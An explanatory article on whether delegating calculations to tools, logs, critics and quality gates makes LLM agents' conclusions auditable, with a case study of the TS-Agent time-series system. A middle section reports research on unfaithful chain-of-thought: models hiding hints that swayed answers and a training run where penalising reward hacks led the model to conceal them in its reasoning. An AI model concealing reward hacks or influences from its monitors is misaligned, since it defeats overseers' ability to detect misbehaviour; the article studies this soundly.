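# Handing quantitative analysis to explicit tools in language-model agents, and whether it makes their conclusions easier to audit

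## Background: tool-using agents and what it means to audit a conclusion

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call ordinary software to do things such as look up a record or run a calculation. In quantitative work, the model can read the question and plan the analysis while conventional programs do the arithmetic. Some systems also log every calculation, review the steps, and run a final check that can hold back an answer. Their designers say that conclusions from these systems are easier to audit than those of a model that answers directly.

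Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. But the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A company could therefore keep logs for years that don't allow readers to check a particular conclusion.

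### From a prompt to a tool call

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and transform language. Training adjusts the strengths of connections in a neural network until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The prompt is the model's input, such as a question, instructions or a table of data. Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps a chain of thought and links them to better results in mathematics, coding and science. The steps are text from the same model, and they may or may not show how it actually reached its answer.

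An invented example illustrates the difference between prompting and tool use. A company's sales table gives third-quarter totals of 412.0 for last year and 462.7 for this year. A manager asks how much third-quarter revenue grew. The correct answer is (462.7 − 412.0) / 412.0 = 0.12306, or 12.3%.

Suppose first that the manager pastes the table into a prompt and the model returns the correct figure for revenue growth, 12.3%. This is black-box prompting, in which the model gets the question and the data and returns an answer with no outside record of how it got there. The answer may include a line of long division, but the model generated that line too, and no other program recorded it. To check the figure, the manager has to redo the calculation from the table.

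Now suppose the same model has two tools, one that reads totals from the sales table and one that computes a percentage change. Two developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe much the same sequence. The harness, the software around the model, first sends the manager's question along with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model replies with a structured request that contains the name of the table-reading tool, the arguments (third quarter, both years) and an identifier for the call. The harness runs the corresponding code on the real table with those arguments and gets back 412.0 and 462.7. It then sends the model the whole conversation plus this result, labelled with the call's identifier. The model can now write another request or a final reply.

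The model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own". It also never receives the tool's code, only the description and the result. If a tool is described as returning net revenue but its code returns gross revenue, nothing in the conversation will reveal the mismatch. What the record contains also depends on whether a tool is called and where it runs. By default, the model's output determines whether a call happens, although OpenAI lets developers force one. Some tools, such as web search and code execution, can run on the model provider's servers, in which case the provider's software, not the customer's, produces the account of what ran.

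Agents that need several calls usually work in a loop. The best-known form is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Each turn consists of a thought, an action and an observation. In the sales example, the agent already has both totals. The model writes a thought, such as "I now need the percentage change from last year's total." It then writes an action, a call to the percentage tool with 412.0 as the old value and 462.7 as the new one. The harness runs the tool and returns the observation, 12.306. On the following turn the model makes no further call and writes its answer, rounded to 12.3%.

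Yao and colleagues define this formally. A ReAct agent chooses from the union *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions it can take in its environment and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from *A* interacts with the environment and returns an observation. A thought, which comes from *L*, returns no observation and only adds text to the context from which the model produces its next step. An auditor should treat the two differently because anyone can rerun the program that produced the number 12.306, whereas the model itself wrote the sentence before it.

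The ReAct loop was a response to chain of thought used alone, which Yao and colleagues called a "static black box" because the model draws only on its own internal representations. They compared the two methods on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and labelled 200 runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of the failures with ReAct, which could search Wikipedia. However, reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and its overall score was slightly lower, at 27.4 against 29.4. These were 2022 models looking up facts, so the figures don't show how well current agents calculate. They do show that outside observations can remove one kind of error while another becomes more common.

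### The log, the critic and the gate

Every tool call and result passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to record them. An evidence log is the stored list of tool calls and results that a conclusion is supposed to be based on. For the manager's question, the log would have two entries.

| Entry | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read totals: sales table, third quarter, both years | 412.0 and 462.7 |
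| 2 | Percentage change: from 412.0 to 462.7 | 12.306 |

The answer is 12.3%, the same as black-box prompting gave, but a second person can now trace the figure back through entry 2 and then entry 1 to the table. This recorded path from raw data to stated result is the figure's provenance.

Evidence logs serve agents as well as auditors. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 47 papers on agents that analyse time-ordered data and classes these logs as a form of memory, which keeps an agent coherent over many steps. A log that is good enough for the agent to continue its work may lack details that an outsider would need.

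A critic is a model that reviews steps or answers and suggests corrections. It is often the agent's own model, prompted to look for faults. In the example, a critic might object if the agent had passed the two totals to the percentage tool in the wrong order. A quality gate is a check that an answer must pass before release. If the answer fails, the agent must improve it or give up, whereas a critic's suggestions are not binding. TS-Agent, a system from JPMorgan AI Research that answers questions about time series, combines the loop, the numerical tools, the log, the critic and the gate. In *TS-Agent*, Liu, Fons and colleagues (2026) say that the critic and the gate "improve reliability and auditability".

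### What "auditable" means

A conclusion is auditable when someone else can check it against a record without having to trust its author. Most writers apply the word to whole systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and, if not, who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the examination of that evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for an agent's decisions and actions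 to stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after a run.

A system can meet these standards in general while one of its conclusions remains uncheckable, so a definition that applies to individual claims is useful. Zhao defines a claim about an agent as auditable once someone has fixed four things before reaching a verdict: the policy that applies and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding. The records must be obtainable, and each must have a named writer. The verdict can then be that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the claim is undecidable because a necessary record is missing.

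In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent sends one after somebody clicks a confirmation in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim fails even though the agent's own log contains something that looks like approval, because the verdict depends on which system wrote each record.

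The definition concerns an agent's conduct, but it can be applied fairly easily to a number. For the claim that revenue grew 12.3%, the formula for percentage growth replaces the policy, and the scope is the third quarter of two named years. The records are the sales table, which the finance department keeps, and the log, which the harness writes. The rule is that applying the formula to the recorded totals and rounding to one decimal place must give 12.3. If the table has since disappeared and the log doesn't contain the totals, the claim is undecidable, even if it is true.

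Auditability is easy to confuse with four related properties, especially accuracy. If the manager forwards only the figure of 12.3% to a colleague who has neither the table nor a log, the colleague has an accurate conclusion but cannot audit it. A wrong conclusion can also be auditable. If the tool had divided the increase by this year's total, the answer would have been 11.0%, and the mistake would have been visible in the log.

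Bengio and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings. An auditor can check the logged 12.3% even if nobody can explain what happened inside the network that requested the calculation. Verma and colleagues make the same distinction for whole systems, saying that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, though both properties help an auditor.

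A result is reproducible if repeating the procedure gives the same result. A model that replies "12.3%" on every run but keeps no record is reproducible but not auditable. Agents' results can often be audited even when they can't be reproduced, since model outputs vary between runs, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. A second run might read the totals one at a time or call a different tool, but the log of the first run would be just as easy to check. In the design described in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), every verified output comes with a proof file for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and an outside auditor can recheck the claim from the recorded tool output without running the language model again.

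An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose the manager had mentioned a rumour of 12.3% growth in the question, and the model had settled on that figure before it called any tool. The logged calculation would still support the number, so the conclusion would be auditable, but an explanation that attributed the answer to the calculation would be unfaithful.

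### Six conditions

The designers argue that tools, a log, a critic and a gate together make conclusions easier to audit than black-box prompting does. This is true only if six conditions hold.

1. Someone else can recompute the numbers. The figure must come from an operation that gives the same result each time, and its inputs must survive. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) makes this a rule: every non-trivial number has to come from a deterministic tool, and a provenance map assigns each one to a particular tool output. A log that noted a call to the percentage tool but left out 412.0 and 462.7 would fall short. Nian and colleagues describe such an action as covered but not recoverable.

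2. The analysis suits the question. Division by the wrong total is one way to miss. Another is to compare the third quarter with the second when the manager meant the same quarter last year, or to include a business that the company bought in the meantime when the manager wanted growth without it. The arithmetic could be perfect in all of these cases.

3. The record is true and complete. These are separate demands. Zhao distinguishes integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, meaning that every relevant event has an entry. Digital signatures can protect an entry from tampering, but they cannot reveal one that nobody ever wrote. If the agent first read a different version of the sales table, got another total and tried again, a reviewer would want to know.

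4. The record supports the claim. Suppose the agent's answer is that revenue grew 12.3% because of new prices. Entry 2 backs the percentage, and nothing in the log bears on prices. *VeriGraph* (2026), which studies agents that analyse data by writing code, found that a correct-looking run can still leave many of the final claims hard to audit.

5. Something stops unsupported claims. A gate that did its job would send the sentence about prices back to the agent, which would then have to find evidence for it or drop it. This requires the gate to recognise that the sentence makes two claims and that the log covers only one.

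6. A reviewer can find errors with realistic effort. Anyone can read two log entries in a minute. An analysis with several hundred calls, some of them retries, is another matter, and a record that nobody has time to read protects nobody. Design can shift the cost: in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, reviewers examine the rules that translate each data source into formal statements once, and every later claim reuses them.

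The gate is one of the conditions, but it is not strictly required for a conclusion to be auditable. If an agent had released the sentence about prices with an honest log, a reader could have audited the sentence and would have rejected it. The gate matters for the many readers who will accept the released answer without opening the log. Faithful explanation is not one of the conditions, because recorded results can justify a claim regardless of why the model wrote it.

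## What can be checked when a model is simply prompted

A reviewer can still run some checks on a bare answer from a model. If the manager's colleague receives the figure of 12.3% and also has the sales table, the colleague can recompute the growth rate, ask the model where the figure came from, or repeat the original question several times. These checks don't need a harness or a log, and they may be enough for a short calculation.

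Recomputing is the most conclusive check because it shows whether the number is right, however the model produced it. This takes seconds for a growth rate based on two totals, but longer analyses take more work because the reviewer has to repeat every step. The reviewer must also know what the model was trying to calculate. The formula is obvious for "revenue grew 12.3%" but not for "revenue became more volatile", which could refer to the standard deviation of monthly revenue or of monthly growth rates, over one year or five. If the reviewer's figure differs from the model's, the reviewer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or used a different definition.

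Asking the model for its sources takes less work. The model might reply that it took the totals from the third-quarter rows, and the colleague can look there and find 412.0 and 462.7. This shows that the sources exist and support the figure, but not that the model used them. A model generates its list of sources in the same way as the rest of its text, and it may have chosen plausible sources after producing the figure. Models also sometimes cite documents that don't exist, and a reviewer has to look up each one to find out.

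Repeated sampling tests whether the answer is stable. If a model gets a certain kind of calculation right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 94% of the time, but sampling five answers costs five times as much. Real errors are often not independent. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated samples frequently share the same unstated assumptions, so a majority vote can repeatedly select the same unsupported belief. For example, if the model takes "grew" to mean growth since the second quarter, five runs may produce five identical wrong answers.

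Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. In tests by Yuan and colleagues with a small Llama model, several instances debating each other gave exactly the right answer to 43.1% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 38.3% for a single chain of thought. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning. In one of their examples, an agent correctly names the book series *Animorphs* after assuming, without checking, that a phrase in the question refers to one of the books.

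### Correct answers without the data

Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, found a large set of questions for which a correct answer does not show that the model read the data. A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as monthly sales. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 8,700 scenarios, each with a short program that generated a matching series. GPT-4 then wrote about 100,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on how a single series would change if circumstances changed. Guessing would score 25%.

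The models answered the questions twice, once with the series in the prompt and once with only descriptive details such as its units and dates. The researchers also wanted questions that models couldn't answer without the data, so they had GPT-4 write a second set about the differences between two series. They discarded every question that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing either series, which removed almost half.

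| Model | One series, data removed | One series, data supplied | Two series, data removed | Two series, data supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 78.4% | 78.8% | 24.7% | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 82.6% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4% | 88.2% | 29.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 51.3% | 52.7% |

On the one-series questions, the models scored between 78% and 92% without seeing the series, and supplying it made almost no difference. This is knowledge leakage, in which a model answers from memory of its training data or from clues in the question instead of from the data supplied. A person could also answer many of these questions without the data, for example by guessing that a coffee shop whose sales peak at 2 p.m. will still peak then if fewer customers come at noon.

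Merrill and colleagues require that, in a fair test, the series and question together make the correct answer much more probable than the question alone does. Formally, *p*(*A*⁺ | *x*, *Q*) should be much greater than *p*(*A*⁺ | *Q*), where *x* is the series, *Q* the question and *A*⁺ the correct answer.

The same two probabilities determine how much a reviewer learns from a correct answer. GPT-4 was right 92.6% of the time without the series. A model that read the series and always answered correctly would be only 1 / 0.926, or 1.08, times as likely to give a correct answer, so a correct answer is practically no evidence that a model read the series. If guessing without the series succeeded only 25% of the time, a correct answer would be up to four times as likely from a model that had read it.

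GPT-4's score of just over 50% on the two-series questions should be interpreted cautiously because GPT-4 had written them. The researchers edited the options in 144 of the questions so that a wrong answer contained numbers close to the right ones. GPT-4 then scored 28.4% both with and without the data. Human data scientists scored 61.7% on the edited questions and 67.0% on the originals, so the series contained the information needed to answer.

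These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones read data. *BEDTIME*, which tested 13 models soon afterwards, found that popular language-only methods largely underperformed at describing time series, while models that also process images did quite well. But leakage remains a problem as models improve, because a model that knows more about the world can answer more questions without looking at the data.

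A reviewer can repeat the experiment with one extra run. If the colleague asks about third-quarter growth without supplying the table and the model still answers 12.3%, the figure has leaked, perhaps from a published earnings report. If the model can't answer, its earlier success probably depended on the table, since 12.3% is much harder to guess than the answer to a four-option question. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a new run rather than the one that produced the original answer. Liu and colleagues cite leakage as a reason for TS-Agent's quality gate, which requires logged results to support an answer. A model could still recall the answer first and collect the results afterwards.

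### Whether written reasoning is a true account

Many models also show some working, and a reviewer can use it without trusting it. The line "(462.7 − 412.0) / 412.0 = 0.123" is easy to check against the table, regardless of how the model reached the figure. Faithfulness matters more when the working reports something the reviewer can't check, such as "I compared all forty regions and found nothing unusual."

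Two experiments from 2023 set the pattern for research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, for instance by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the written explanations never mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks, including school science and algebra, then cut its reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes.

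If an inserted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. In the sales example, an experimenter could change 462.7 to 472.7 in the model's working. If the model relies on its working, its answer should change from 12.3% to 14.7%. According to Young's summary, Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the written reasoning on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

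Later studies turned to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. An early comparison, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that they mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. But they still leave many out. Anthropic's 2025 study inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research that found cases of a reasoning model writing that it saw no hints while using one.

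Young extended the hint experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions over 41,832 runs, with hints such as a user's suggested answer or a clue in the question's metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

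The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Young also reports that, in a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. This result matters more to a manager who sees only the final answer, because the explanation there may be much less complete than the reasoning behind it.

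Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures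 are evidence of what such pressure can do, not of how often released Gemini models hide reward hacks.

Other recent work also suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down and how far it can control what it writes, both of which make its written reasoning less revealing. Better base models and some changes in architecture improve the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase the second. OpenAI treats both as imperfect measures, but expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers see less visible reasoning in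 OpenAI's Astra model. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) accepts that monitoring a model's written reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but recommends investing in it alongside other safety methods. It argues that the reasoning can be useful without reflecting everything inside the model, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that a monitor is looking for. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the standard used in the hint experiments. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the written steps might have contributed to the answer even if the hint did too.

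This is a good reply, but how much it helps a reviewer depends on how often the model discloses what influenced it. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint swayed an answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. If the model mentions the hints that sway it 25% of the time, the reviewer should still put the chance at 43%. If it mentions them 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. Both figures assume that the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. An admission is informative at either rate, but silence is useful evidence only if the model usually discloses such hints. Reviewers usually don't know how often a given model does so on the kind of question they are checking.

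### Three set-ups that comparisons run together

Simple prompting looks weakest when compared with an agent that has tools, a log, a critic and a gate. Many systems are possible between these two, and the most important is the same model with a code tool, which runs short programs the model writes.

| Set-up | Source of the 12.3% | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | The model's own text | The figure, by recomputing it from the table |
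| Same model with a code tool | A program that the model writes and other software runs | The program, its inputs and its output, if someone keeps them |
| Full design with log and checks | Tool calls that the harness runs and records | Each logged call and result, and the outcome of the checks |

A code tool alone can provide much of what the designers of full systems promise. If the program reads the two totals from the table and divides the increase by last year's figure, anyone can check the formula and run the program again. This also removes some of the uncertainty about written reasoning, because the program actually produced the number. Lyu and colleagues used this principle in Faithful CoT, a method in which a model translates a question into a program and a solver computes the answer. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be translated into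 symbols. Even for the sales question, a program can show how the model calculated growth, but not why it chose to compare those two quarters.

Measuring what the log, the critic and the gate add would require comparing a full design with the same model using only a code tool. A comparison with a model that has no tools mixes their effects with that of exact calculation. Liu and colleagues contrast TS-Agent with approaches that "directly map time series input into final answer". On TimeSeriesExam, a set of 763 multiple-choice questions, they compare TS-Agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, with published scores for four other models. None of the four is GPT-4o mini, with or without a code tool, so the comparison can't isolate what the log or the checks contribute, and it measures accuracy rather than auditability.

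Today's leading chat assistants mostly resemble the model with a code tool. When a user uploads a spreadsheet, the assistant often calculates the answer by writing and running a program, which the user can often read. The same assistant may answer a short question about pasted figures without running any code. These assistants generally lack a gate that compares every claim in the reply with a complete log. If a full design outperforms a model without tools, that is therefore weak evidence for replacing such an assistant with the full design, because the assistant may already have the tool responsible for much of the improvement.

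## TS-Agent: a complete design with tools, log, critic and gate

TS-Agent has every part of the full design, and its developers describe each in enough detail to examine separately. JPMorgan AI Research published the system in October 2025 and revised the paper in April 2026. The agent receives one or more time series and a question in ordinary English, such as which weeks of a month were cloudy, and answers by running statistical functions on the data. *Structured Agentic Workflows for Financial Time-Series Modeling with LLMs and Reflective Feedback* describes a different system, also called TS-Agent, that automates building financial models.

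Liu and colleagues distinguish two types of question. An understanding question is about a property of the series, such as its trend or variance, and a single function can often answer it: *y* = *f*(*X*), where *X* is the series and *y* the answer. A reasoning question requires a conclusion drawn from several properties: *y* = Φ(*f*₁(*X*), …, *f*ₙ(*X*)). For example, an analyst choosing the best investment among several stocks would consider their trends, volatilities and correlations together. TS-Agent's tools compute the properties, and the language model combines them.

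This division also limits what a reviewer can recompute. Anyone with the data can rerun the functions *f*, but Φ is a judgement that the model makes in text. A reviewer can read it and disagree with it, but can't rerun it as a program.

### The loop and its tools

TS-Agent works in a ReAct loop. At step *k*, the model writes a thought *θ*ₖ, chooses a tool *t*ₖ with arguments *α*ₖ, and receives an observation *o*ₖ:

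- Thought: *θ*ₖ = *f*_LLM(*q*, *τ*₁:ₖ₋₁, *L*ₖ₋₁)
- Action: *a*ₖ = (*t*ₖ, *α*ₖ)
- Observation: *o*ₖ = *t*ₖ(*X*; *α*ₖ)

Here *q* is the question, *τ* is the trace of earlier thoughts and actions, and *L* is the evidence log. The harness adds each observation to the log for possible use in the next thought. The loop continues until the model judges the evidence sufficient or the question undecidable. TS-Reasoner, an earlier agent, instead has the model write a complete plan before any program runs.

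The series *X* appears only in the third formula. The model never receives the data directly and can learn about them only through a tool, so every claim drawn from the data has a logged result behind it. The model can still guess from the wording of the question, but a reviewer can see that the evidence is missing.

The formulas also divide the record into a log of observations and a trace of the thoughts and actions that led to them. For the sales question, the log would contain 12.306, and the call that produced it would be in the trace. Liu and colleagues say the tools write their outputs to the log "with provenance". A reviewer could work from the log alone only if that provenance included the arguments of each call.

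The October version groups the tools into four families, according to what they return.

| Family | Returns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Another series | Select a date range, split a series into segments, convert daily data to weekly |
| Detection and classification | A label | Trend direction, anomalies, seasonality, change points |
| Numerical operations | A number | Mean, autocorrelation, percentage change between two dates |
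| Relations and comparison | A number or a label | Correlation, similarity of shape, whether one series helps to predict another |

The April revision has six kinds of tool. In both versions, the agent can also request a new tool, such as a "volatility-adjusted moving average", by describing it in words.

Some of these outputs are easier to audit than others. A reviewer can recompute a percentage change with a calculator. The trend classifier's labels, "up", "down" and "flat", are harder to check because each depends on a threshold that the output doesn't show. Two reasonable definitions of "flat" could give different labels for the same series, so a reviewer needs the tool's code and settings to check the label. Tools made on demand are even harder to audit because their code didn't exist before the run. In the October version, the tool generator returns a short description of the new function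 and how to call it. A reviewer can't tell what the function computed unless the harness also saves the code.

### From the question to the required evidence

The critic and the gate need some way to decide whether the agent has gathered enough evidence. TS-Agent uses keyword rules, which turn each question into three things:

φ(*q*) = (task, schema, *R*)

The task is the type of question, and the schema is the form the answer must take, such as one of four options. *R* is the set of required predicates, the facts that the log must establish before the agent can answer. For example, the rules classify "In which part of the time series does the anomaly occur?" as a multiple-choice question about the location of an anomaly and require two predicates: that the series has an anomaly, and that the anomaly is at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

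After *k* steps, the covered set *C*ₖ contains every required predicate that some entry in the log verifies. The gap set *G*ₖ contains the rest:

*C*ₖ = {*r* ∈ *R* : some entry in *L*ₖ verifies *r*},  *G*ₖ = *R* \ *C*ₖ

A rule for growth questions might require last year's total, this year's total and the percentage change. Entry 1 in the manager's log, which contains 412.0 and 462.7, would cover the two totals and leave the percentage change in the gap set. Entry 2 would supply the percentage change, leaving the gap set empty.

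After every action, the agent's own model acts as a critic. It is prompted to check whether the tool suits the current goal and the question, whether the output is plausible given the earlier evidence, and whether the log now contains everything needed to answer the question. Its feedback becomes part of the trace.

The quality gate runs when the agent proposes an answer *ŷ*:

Γ(*q*, *L*ₖ, φ(*q*), *ŷ*) = accept, or reject with reasons Δₖ

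The gate accepts an answer only if it fits the schema, the gap set is empty, and no contradictions remain. Otherwise, it rejects the answer with specific reasons, such as "missing trend_direction" or "contradictory seasonality labels", and the agent gathers more evidence. If the agent runs out of steps before the gate accepts an answer, the system outputs AGENT_FAILURE with the unresolved reasons. A reviewer can use this output to see what evidence is missing, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers gives no credit for it.

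A reviewer can read the gate's rules in advance and work out what they will require, which is an advantage over a second model's opinion. But the gate can enforce only those rules, so a poorly supported answer can still pass in at least three ways.

The most serious is that the rules derive the required predicates from the question, so they can miss an unsupported claim that appears only in the answer. If the manager asks how much revenue grew, nothing in the question would make the rules require evidence about prices. The answer could then claim without support that new prices caused the growth, unless the schema allowed only a number.

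The answer may also disagree with the evidence. Suppose the log places the anomaly in the middle of the series, but the agent answers "end". The answer fits the schema, and the log verifies both predicates. The check for contradictions might catch the mistake, but Liu and colleagues' example is conflicting labels, and they do not list agreement between *ŷ* and the log as a separate check.

Finally, the rules may misclassify the question. Someone might ask whether anything odd happened in March without using any of the rules' keywords for anomalies. If no rule matches and the system has no fallback, *R* is empty, so the gap set is also empty and the gate enforces nothing.

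### The cloudy weeks

Liu and colleagues illustrate the whole process with two series of hourly solar panel output, each a month long. Output peaks at noon, falls to zero at night and drops during cloudy weather. The agent has to identify the cloudy weeks in each series.

1. The agent treats cloudy weather as an anomaly and calls the anomaly detector on both series at once. The tool accepts only one series and returns an error. The critic's feedback gives the correct arguments.

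2. The agent runs the detector on each series separately. The tool finds no anomalies in the first series and one in the second, at point 388. The critic suggests dividing the data into weeks.

3. The agent splits each series into four segments and compares their mean output. It answers that the second week was cloudy in the first series, and the second and fourth weeks in the second. Liu and colleagues give this as the correct answer.

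The critic's second intervention was more valuable than its first. At the first step, the error message would probably have led the agent to correct its arguments anyway. At the second, the detector ran properly and returned accurate results, but it detects isolated unusual points, and a cloudy spell lasts for days. An agent that stopped there would have given a wrong answer with no errors in its log. The gate might not have helped either, because if the keyword rules had classed this as a question about anomalies, the detector's results could have covered every required predicate.

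The trace lets readers question several parts of the analysis. Liu and colleagues leave the weekly means out of the published trace, so readers can't see how far output fell in the weeks the agent called cloudy. The agent also sets no threshold. It reasons only that a lower mean would indicate cloudy weather, but in any four weeks some will have lower means than others. Splitting a 30-day month into four equal parts gives segments of seven and a half days, which may not match calendar weeks.

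Point 388 is also puzzling. In hourly data it falls on the seventeenth day, in the third segment, but the agent did not call that week cloudy. It may have had a good reason, since one strange reading doesn't make a week cloudy, but it never explains why it set the reading aside. The published trace ends with the answer and omits the gate's decision. If a model had replied only "second week, and second and fourth weeks", a reviewer would have had no reason to ask about any of this.

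### Results on four benchmarks

TS-Agent uses GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Liu and colleagues present it as a strength that the design does well even with a lightweight model. But the results come from a model far behind current ones, and newer models might use the tools better or need them less.

TimeSeriesExam tests five categories of understanding. For each category, the table below compares TS-Agent with the best baseline in the October version and with GPT-4o given plots of the series. The last column comes from *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), which also gives the number of questions in each category.

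| Category | Questions | TS-Agent | Best baseline, October version | GPT-4o with plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 371 | 0.71 | 0.65 (o1) | 0.78 |
| Noise | 87 | 0.61 | 0.65 (GPT-4o) | 0.77 |
| Anomaly detection | 129 | 0.57 | 0.58 (o1) | 0.54 |
| Similarity | 113 | 0.57 | 0.66 (DeepSeek) | 0.78 |
| Causality | 63 | 0.55 | 0.37 (o1) | 0.61 |

TS-Agent leads its own baselines in two categories and trails in three. Its largest lead is in causality, where most questions ask whether one series helps to predict another, and TS-Agent has a tool that runs a standard statistical test for this. But the category has only 63 questions, so the lead over o1 amounts to about 11 more correct answers. When GPT-4o can look at plots, it does better than TS-Agent in four of the five categories without running any calculations. According to *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), a later revision of the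 exam corrected some questions that were ambiguous or wrong.

The second benchmark tests whether a system can detect and classify features of a series, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of task. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. In the October version, TS-Agent was ahead in detecting trends (0.82 against 0.79 for GPT-4) and volatility (0.77 against 0.73 for Phi-3). It was behind GPT-4 in detecting seasonality (0.86 against 0.94) and structural breaks (0.53 against 0.59).

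TS-Agent's score of 0.53 on fixed correlation was the best result in the October version, where the next system scored 0.48, but in the April revision GPT-4o scores 0.82. This loss is odd because TS-Agent has a tool that computes correlations exactly. The agent may have called the wrong tool, or it may have misjudged what counts as a strong correlation. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the logs of the failed runs would help a reviewer do so.

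The third benchmark is the set of questions by Merrill and colleagues described in the previous section. On questions about two series, TS-Agent scored 57.3%. The best baseline, GPT-4 with images of the series, scored 53.6%, and people scored 67.0%. TS-Agent's lead is weaker evidence of reasoning from data than it seems, because GPT-4 did nearly as well without any series. Liu and colleagues do not report a score on the harder, edited questions.

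On questions about one series, TS-Agent scored 80.5%, well below GPT-4's 92.3%. The gate may have stopped it from making good guesses. But models could mostly answer these questions without the data, so a model that was guessing might also score 80.5%. Feeding the tools an unrelated series would be a more direct test. If the agent's answers stayed the same, it would not be using the evidence it had collected.

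The fourth benchmark, MMTS-Bench, appears in the April revision. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,424 questions in four subsets. Base covers simple features of synthetic series, and InWild requires reasoning about real ones. Match questions require identifying the most similar series, and Align questions require choosing the description that fits a series. The table compares TS-Agent with three models that Yin and colleagues tested. ChatTS is a language model with extra training on time series, and GPT-5 High had no tools.

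| Subset | TS-Agent | ChatTS | GPT-4o | GPT-5 High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| InWild | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Match | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Align | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
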